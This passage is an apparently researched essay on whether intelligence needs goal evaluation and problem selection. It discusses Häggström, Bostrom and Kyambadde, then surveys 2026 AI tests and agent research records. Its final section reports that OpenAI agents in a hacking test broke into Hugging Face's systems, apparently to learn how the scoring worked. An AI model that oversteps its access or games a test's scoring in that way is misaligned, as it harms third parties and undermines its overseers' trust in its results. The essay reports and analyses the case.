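There are exceptions, as when a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip-maker will rewrite its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental.

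Häggström also answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. Müller and Cannon had imagined a vastly improved Go program that could conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that the program could certainly consider the second idea but might not accept it, because more intelligence also makes one better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is not better when the number of wins stays the same. If "better" means "more in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the program might agree that keeping promises is better and not care.

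Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. The paperclip-maker would then reason its way to a better goal. He is sceptical but doesn't rule this out. He also acknowledges that part of his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips.

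His reply is persuasive about a machine with a single goal that it knows perfectly, but much less persuasive as an argument that human-level intelligence doesn't include reflection on goals. In rejecting the first of the four possibilities, he agrees that anything that matches people in all relevant ways *can* reflect on its final goals. And if all intelligence is instrumental, reflecting on goals is part of intelligence too, since it also serves some goal.

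People also have several goals, and are often unsure what those goals are. Häggström treats our flexibility about goals as a symptom of confusion. That may be partly true, but finding out what one cares about most is difficult, and some people are much better at it than others. Bostrom allows that an agent may have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. Such an agent would have good reason to criticise and change its other goals, since doing so would help it get what it wants.

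### Judging a goal and acting on the judgement

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the ability to evaluate a goal and the ability to be moved by that evaluation as one. Evaluating a goal means working out what pursuing it would lead to, whether it conflicts with other goals, and how it compares with them by some standard. Being moved by the evaluation means changing what one wants or does because of it. Three cases help separate these abilities.

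The first is a mathematician who has lost all interest in her work and in almost everything else. She still answers her colleagues' questions, mostly so they will leave her alone, and her proofs are as good as ever. Hume and Bostrom would say her intelligence is intact. A Kantian might say she neglects a duty to use her abilities, but that is not a criticism of her intelligence.

Her colleagues could check by asking her which of two unsolved problems a young mathematician should work on. Suppose she says the first would probably take ten years and interest only a few specialists, while the second would connect two fields and could start with an easy special case. Then she can evaluate goals very well and lacks only motivation. If she had no idea why anyone would prefer one problem to the other, we would be much more inclined to say that she had lost some of her understanding of mathematics.

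Guan rejects the view that intelligence is just instrumental rationality, and would probably rate her intelligence lower. In Guan's view, intelligence arises from a network of motivations together with the ability to adapt, so someone with almost no motivations would seem to have little intelligence. That is hard to believe of someone who still proves difficult theorems. Guan also mentions a man who makes a lot of money because house prices rise in his neighbourhood, which he didn't predict. This example shows that success isn't enough for intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs motivation of its own, since the man also lacked skill at prediction and planning.

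The second case is a researcher who always works on the topics her director sets. Both sides can agree that she may have full intelligence. A Humean can say that she wants a steady salary or enjoys solving puzzles more than looking for them. A Kantian can say that she set herself the end of doing the job, which nobody could have forced her to adopt. Whether she has full intelligence depends on whether she would notice that a topic was pointless. If the director asked her to measure something that another laboratory had already measured precisely, a good researcher would see the problem, even if she didn't care and did the work anyway.

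The last case is a water company's repair-scheduling system, whose managers have told it to finish as many repairs a week as possible. When an engineer asks it to assess this target, it gives an excellent criticism. It explains that the target favours quick, trivial jobs, so the slow leak near the hospital may never reach the top of the list. However good its criticism, it goes back to scheduling trivial jobs every time.

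Whether this is a failure of intelligence depends on the system's final goal. If that goal is to keep water flowing to the people who need it most, and the system treats the number of repairs as a means to it, then the system is using a means it knows doesn't work. That is Hume's second kind of unreasonableness, and a serious fault in the system's problem solving. If the number of repairs is itself the final goal, the system has only described how that goal measures up to someone else's standard. Like the Go program with the Ten Commandments, it can recognize that the criticism is correct without being motivated by it.

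The second version resembles what philosophers call weakness of will. A smoker may explain clearly why he should stop and then light another cigarette, but nobody concludes that he is stupid. Müller and Cannon discuss whether an AI could likewise have moral insight without moral motivation. They think this is possible but raises difficult questions, because one tradition, which includes Kant, holds that really knowing what is right gives a person some motivation to do it. Hume denied this. If the tradition is right, an agent whose criticisms never motivated it at all wouldn't fully understand them, though the system still seems to understand pipes and hospitals.

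The cases suggest a narrower version of step 2. Full intelligence plausibly requires the ability to evaluate possible problems and goals, but not acting on the evaluation or even wanting to. On this reading, an Oracle of Delphi that could rank a city's problems would not also need initiative to be fully intelligent.

A Humean may object that a final goal can't be evaluated, because any evaluation has to appeal to some other goal. Müller and Cannon think a view like this implies that people who disagree about ethics can't discuss which position is better. Häggström calls this a straw man and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily, despite his doubts about objective moral truth. Even without such truth, people can ask whether a goal depends on a mistake, conflicts with something they value more, or ignores a difference they would care about if they noticed it.

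Past that point, the answer depends on whether there are objective truths about what is worth wanting. If there are, someone who can't see them is missing something an intellect might grasp. Bostrom could reply that seeing them takes a faculty other than intelligence, which fits his instrumental definition. But if people normally have that faculty, others could still count it as part of full intelligence. If there are no such truths, any remaining disagreement is only about what people want.

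### Whether a problem solver needs feelings

Some people think motivation can't be neatly separated from problem solving. In a doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) argues that felt states such as hunger help people recognise problems, care about them and act. He defines intelligence as the capacity for problem solving, so his argument challenges the idea that feelings only supply goals from outside intelligence.

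Kyambadde compares a person and a robot that both fetch an apple. The person feels hungry, sees the apple, remembers enjoying apples before and decides to eat it. The robot also finds the apple, and may extract energy from it, but its designers decided what would count as a problem, what would motivate the robot and how it should proceed. The designers therefore deserve much of the credit for the robot's solution, while the person came up with hers herself. Kyambadde adds that every uncontroversial example of general intelligence has experiences, so he thinks it is a gamble to build a general intelligence without anything that plays the same role.

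The comparison overstates how far the person's motives are her own, since evolution gave her hunger much as the designers gave the robot its instructions. The argument from known examples is also weak. All the uncontroversial examples also have living cells, but that doesn't show that a problem solver needs cells.

Kyambadde gives a functionalist answer, on which a state matters for what it does and not for how it feels. Scientists can reproduce some effects of weightlessness on the body in a diving aircraft without getting rid of gravity. Similarly, a machine might reproduce what hunger does without feeling hungry. He thinks hunger can do its job because it is recognisable, differs from other states, continues over time and varies in strength. Overheating in a laptop has all four features. So a machine could have a low-battery signal that grew stronger as the power ran down, competed with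 its other signals and eventually made it look for a socket.

Kyambadde notes that blind people can learn to "see" through touch or sound, which suggests that different experiences can serve the same function. But these people still feel or hear something, so the studies show that one kind of experience can replace another, not that a system could do without experience. Kyambadde also mentions plants, which respond to their surroundings in complicated ways and may feel nothing, though how much intelligence this shows is open to dispute.

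The functionalist answer still seems likely to be right about solving problems, because hunger doesn't seem to contribute anything to finding food beyond information and an impulse to act. If it is wrong, and only felt states can make anything matter to an agent, a machine without feelings would have no final goals of its own. It might still judge other people's goals, as the mathematician can judge problems that don't interest her.

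### Responsibility and moral status

Even if motivation isn't part of intelligence, it affects how we should treat an agent. Müller and Cannon explain that philosophers commonly set two conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. The *epistemic condition* concerns what the person should have known at the time. The *control condition* requires the person to be responsive to reasons for and against the action, including moral ones. The water company's scheduling system has the relevant knowledge, but criticism never changes what it does, so it seems to fail the control condition. If the hospital runs out of water, the managers who set the target are more clearly to blame than the system.

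Hume contrasts Oedipus, who killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, with the emperor Nero, who killed his mother knowing who she was. Oedipus made a mistake of fact, but we condemn Nero for what he wanted and what he was willing to do to get it. So we can blame someone for his goals without doubting his intelligence.

Moral status may also depend on goals. Kant held that rational beings who can set their own ends are ends in themselves, and that others must not treat them merely as tools. If he was right, a machine that really set its own ends might have a moral claim on us that a more intelligent machine without that ability would lack. Others think the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status. On that view, the apathetic mathematician's colleagues would owe her relief from a painful illness even if she had stopped setting herself any goals. They would owe the same to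 a suffering animal, even one far less intelligent than she is.

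## What current AI systems do when tasks vary and the problem is not given

Calculators and chess machines solve problems without being general, but they are no longer typical of AI. The leading systems of 2026 discuss almost any subject, write software and prove theorems, so they less obviously fit step 3 of the four-step argument, which holds that a system can solve problems independently and still lack generality, problem selection or both. Tests and work records from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how far these systems fall short in generality and in problem selection.

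### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. It scores AI systems using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of tests and finding which scores correlate. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each is worth 10 points out of 100.

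| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
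| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and calculate quickly | 3 | 3 |
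| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did worst at storing long-term memories, where it scored zero. Someone who starts a job on Monday knows by Friday where the files are and whom to ask. By this scoring, GPT-5 would not retain what it learned during the week. Hendrycks and colleagues say that engineers hide this weakness by feeding a model huge amounts of text at once or letting it search a database. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can create a false impression of generality.

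The total depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system can earn 9 points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next. GPT-5 would score about 44 if memory storage counted for 30 points instead of 10 and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally. It would score about 63 if memory storage counted for nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

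A plain average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. But a rule that let nothing make up for a zero would be too strict. If we multiplied the ten scores together, GPT-5 would get zero overall, and so would a person with severe amnesia who could still reason, read and hold a conversation. Such a person has lost an important ability but still has some intelligence.

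A perfect score represents someone who has mastered every area tested. Many adults haven't, so a score of 57 also doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 57 per cent as general as an ordinary adult. GPT-5 lost points because it couldn't keep a beat or judge simple musical patterns, which some highly intelligent people can't do either.

These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on the published scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4, a later model, to do better when it works as an agent, especially on memory. This judgement is informal but plausible, because an agent can save notes in files and read them later, though it is harder to say whether such notes should count as memory.

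The ten abilities do not include choosing a problem, so a system could score 100 without ever having decided what to work on. The planning task, for example, supplies the cities and dates, and a task that tests for alternative solutions asks how to get a reluctant child to school. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performance on request is enough.

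### Games without instructions

GPT-5 also failed a small test of adaptation, worth one point, in which the solver must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests much the same ability on a larger scale. It belongs to the series of grid puzzles that François Chollet began and follows his view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills.

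The games come without instructions. The paper that introduced them, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states that the player is "never told the objective". According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player sees at each turn one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares, the actions available, and how many levels it has completed. The actions may be arrow keys, clicks on a square or an undo button. The player has to experiment to find out what the shapes represent, what the actions do to them and what completes a level.

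Only completed levels earn credit, later levels count for more, and a player loses credit for using more actions than the human baseline. To set that baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This standard is slightly demanding because it excludes people who gave up.

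Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its *harness*, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps from earlier turns.

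According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the adapter. Two settings lower, at "high", it scored 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. Better memory management also reduced the cost of running the model, from about $26,000 for the best Standard run to about $19,000 for the best adapter run.

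TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter even with reasoning set to "none". That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so keeping more of the conversation may explain much of the gain. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapter with an older model's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness, which could mislead readers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about three times as well once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

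TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so the model must still have worked out their rules. The 62.7 per cent figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher figure may be fairer for comparing it with people, who don't lose their memory between moves. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

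ARC Prize had expected that kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. However, the measure includes only experience within the game, not what Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition would discount. The memory the adapter preserves also lasts only for the game being played, so it doesn't show that Astra could learn a job over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the lack of such long-term learning was the most serious weakness.

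Some of the earlier failures may have come more from perception than from reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five ARC-AGI-3 games to text, replacing the grids with short strings of characters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules in advance. The text versions could not reproduce the games' logic exactly, because some of the original puzzles are spatial. People were also more efficient than models on the original games but not on the text versions. Still, the result suggests that a low score on the original games can overstate how badly a model reasons about something new.

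### A hidden goal is still somebody else's

One of the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test is "goal-setting", which the original paper describes as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. In these games, however, the designers decided what completes a level. Astra has to discover that goal, but it doesn't decide which problem is worth solving. A player who ignored the level and arranged the squares into a beautiful pattern would score nothing.

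Discovering the goal is closer to formulating a problem than to solving one, and Astra did much of the formulating as well as the solving. It took notes on the games in an algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played, listing the objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. In a separate trial where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and the patrols' movements, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

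This weakens the complaint that current systems depend on people to formulate every task, but only for small, tidy worlds. ARC Prize says that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Players also know that there is a goal to find, whereas a clerk filing a town's bus figures doesn't know whether there is anything to notice.

### Who did what

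Problem selection is harder to test than generality because the tester chooses the problem in nearly every test. Separating four jobs makes the best-known cases of 2026 easier to assess.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who formulated it | Who solved it | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Game designers | Designers, though the player must work out the rules and goal | GPT-6 Astra, in nearly every game with the adapter | The game software |
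| 68 unsolved Erdős problems | The mathematician Thomas Bloom | Mathematicians; people and AI wrote the formal versions | GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run | A proof-checking program |
| Ten mathematical results (OpenAI's announcement) | OpenAI | Mathematicians | GPT-6 Astra | A proof checker; mathematicians still had to judge importance |
| Two unpublished AI research questions | The researchers who wrote the original papers | The same researchers; AI agents chose hypotheses | Agents did the engineering but did not answer the questions | The same researchers |
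| Research at OpenAI (self-report) | People set the priorities | Mostly people | Agents, often with human help | People |
| Research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic (self-report) | People, who supply the prompt | People in outline, Claude in detail | Claude does most of the task | People supervise |

People chose the problem in every row of the table, but this doesn't show that the systems couldn't have chosen it themselves. Einstein's assigned work at the patent office didn't show whether he could choose his own problems either.

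### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Critics of earlier AI proofs said that some of his problems had stayed open only because few people had looked at them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test that meets this criticism. Epoch AI asked Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, to pick the ones he thought most significant and difficult. He picked 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026.

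A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a program can check the result. It has $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. It can consult an offline library of mathematics papers but not the internet. Five models each attempted every problem once. Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 by finding a counterexample and proved another for $247. The other four models solved none of the problems.

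Only two of the 68 problems were solved, about 3 per cent, but those two solutions are very good evidence of independent solving. There was no known answer to memorise, and the checker, rather than people, separated good attempts from bad ones. If these solutions don't show at least minimal intelligence, it is hard to imagine a test of problem solving that could.

The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability too. Lean requires every step to rest on results that someone has already written in the language, and many important results are missing. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might therefore solve a problem but run out of money before it could write the solution in Lean.

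Epoch made further attempts, which don't count towards the score, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including these, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single failure is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. But it failed every attempt at the other 63 problems, most of which it tried between two and five times.

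Epoch AI's September conclusion that AI breakthroughs of this kind were real but fairly uncommon already looks cautious. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

In the test, Bloom had to judge which of the 652 questions other mathematicians would care about, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five of that quality. The models never had to make a comparable judgement. They also didn't have to decide how to divide their effort among the problems, since each problem came with its own budget.

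A small change to the test would make the models decide which problems to work on. Epoch could give a model all 68 problems at once and a single budget of $20,400 ($300 per problem). A model that spent the money on the problems it was most likely to solve would be selecting problems, but only by how easy they were. To test whether it could also recognise importance, Epoch could give it all 652 problems and ask it to choose the best 68 and explain its choices.

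OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that Astra had solved ten major problems is weaker evidence than Epoch's test because the company disclosed less about how it got the results. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that OpenAI asked the model to try a set of open problems. OpenAI admitted trying others without success but didn't say how many, which eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticizes. Ten successes would be astonishing if it tried 20 problems, but less so if it tried 2,000.

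SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that a Lean check removes the need to trust the model's proof, but mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Nothing in the proof can settle whether the result matters, since even a correct proof, such as one showing that some list contains 4,613 prime numbers, may interest nobody.

### What "leading" research means

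Inside AI companies, agents now do a large share of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

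These are a company's reports about itself, but this admission is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest in looking advanced. OpenAI also sorted what its agents wrote into six kinds of research work. The first, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

However, the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. A director can redirect a laboratory in one sentence, while the resulting program may run to thousands of lines, so the fraction would be small even if agents made some of the decisions. The fraction also depends on what the staff ask for. Researchers who enjoy choosing their own topics may never ask an agent to suggest one, even if its suggestions would be good.

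The report also gives some evidence of how independently the agents solve problems. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish between a trivial correction and the idea that made the solution possible. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, which relays an account in Fortune, describes OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, as a researcher that can generate research questions and needs less supervision. So by the company's own account, generating questions is one of the things it has yet to achieve.

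Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the term comes from an Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). The figure is easy to misread because "leads" refers to AL4, at which the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt but a person still supervises.

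At AL4, Claude may lead a task that an Anthropic employee thought of, although people who lead a project have usually had a say in whether to do it. Only the description of AL5 includes identifying the problem, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

Claude's failure to reach AL5 is only weak evidence that it can't identify problems, because AL5 requires a system to determine what needs doing and then develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. A system that identified excellent research questions would still fall short of AL5 if its employer insisted on approving every deployment. A rating below AL5 can therefore show that a system lacks full autonomy without showing which requirement it fails to meet.

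Anthropic based the index on its internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings. An earlier review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives some reason for caution. It examined an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about how people used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and such questions are known to be hard to answer accurately. The new index avoids some of these faults by using work records instead of a survey, but Anthropic is still rating its own progress.

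### Two papers and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more room to choose. They found two groups of researchers whose papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data in a table differ from the data a model was built to handle. The researchers wrote out their central questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

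Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. It had to choose its own hypotheses, experiments and evidence, and decide when it had answered the question. People had chosen the large problem, but the agent faced dozens of smaller choices about what to work on next.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the researchers rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

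The agents had more trouble testing ideas than having them. Both groups of researchers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and dropped the ideas within ten hours. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, without trying the other two on its list.

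The agents could also get criticism from AI reviewers, but they didn't use it well. Across 15 rounds, the reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts thought most damaging, such as hand-picked data, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight instead of singling out the serious ones, and responded by adding caveats.

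The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. It also had no human comparison, and few people could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days on a question that the original researchers had spent months on. Lack of time or money doesn't explain the result, though, since both agents finished with hours to spare and over half of their model budget unspent.

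A second run of one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't limited to one company's model. Both models are older than Astra. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or simply stuck to an early conclusion. Some of the failures were failures to follow instructions, such as limits on the paper's length, and have little to do with choosing problems.

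Kirgis and colleagues mention earlier systems that produced research papers from start to finish. Three papers by one of these systems, AI Scientist-v2, entered blind review at a conference workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as they had agreed to beforehand. Such results are weak evidence of judgement, because reviewing at AI conferences is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones reviewers liked.

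The study by Kirgis and colleagues is therefore better evidence about judgement in research, although it is small. It suggests that in mid-2026 agents could list sensible directions but were poor at deciding which to pursue, how long to persist and when to start again. Programs that invent their own training exercises avoid this difficulty because a computer can score each exercise immediately, whereas nobody has a comparable way to score a research question when it is first proposed.

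### Actions nobody requested

AI agents in 2026 also took actions that nobody had requested, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September alone. An agent that does this may seem to have chosen its own goal, which would supply the missing ability to select problems, but in an unwelcome way.

Alternatively, the AI may have chosen an unexpected means to the goal it already had. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Nobody assigned the break-in, but it looks like a means to a good score, much as a student might break into the school office to read the marking scheme in order to pass an exam.

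One way to tell the difference is to check whether an agent continues the action once it stops serving the task. A new goal would be a better explanation if the agents had kept exploring Hugging Face's systems after learning everything useful about the scoring, or had abandoned the test to explore them. Even this would not be conclusive, because an agent may misjudge what is useful, as people do when they spend a morning tidying their desk before starting work.

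These agents decided on their own to find out how the scoring worked. Choosing a means is still choosing what to work on, so they were selecting problems in the sense that generality already covers, where the choice serves a further aim. But they either didn't recognize or ignored that nobody who set the test would have wanted them to solve that problem by breaking into another company. An agent that didn't recognize this had a gap in its ability to evaluate goals, while one that recognized it and carried on anyway had a fault in its motivation.
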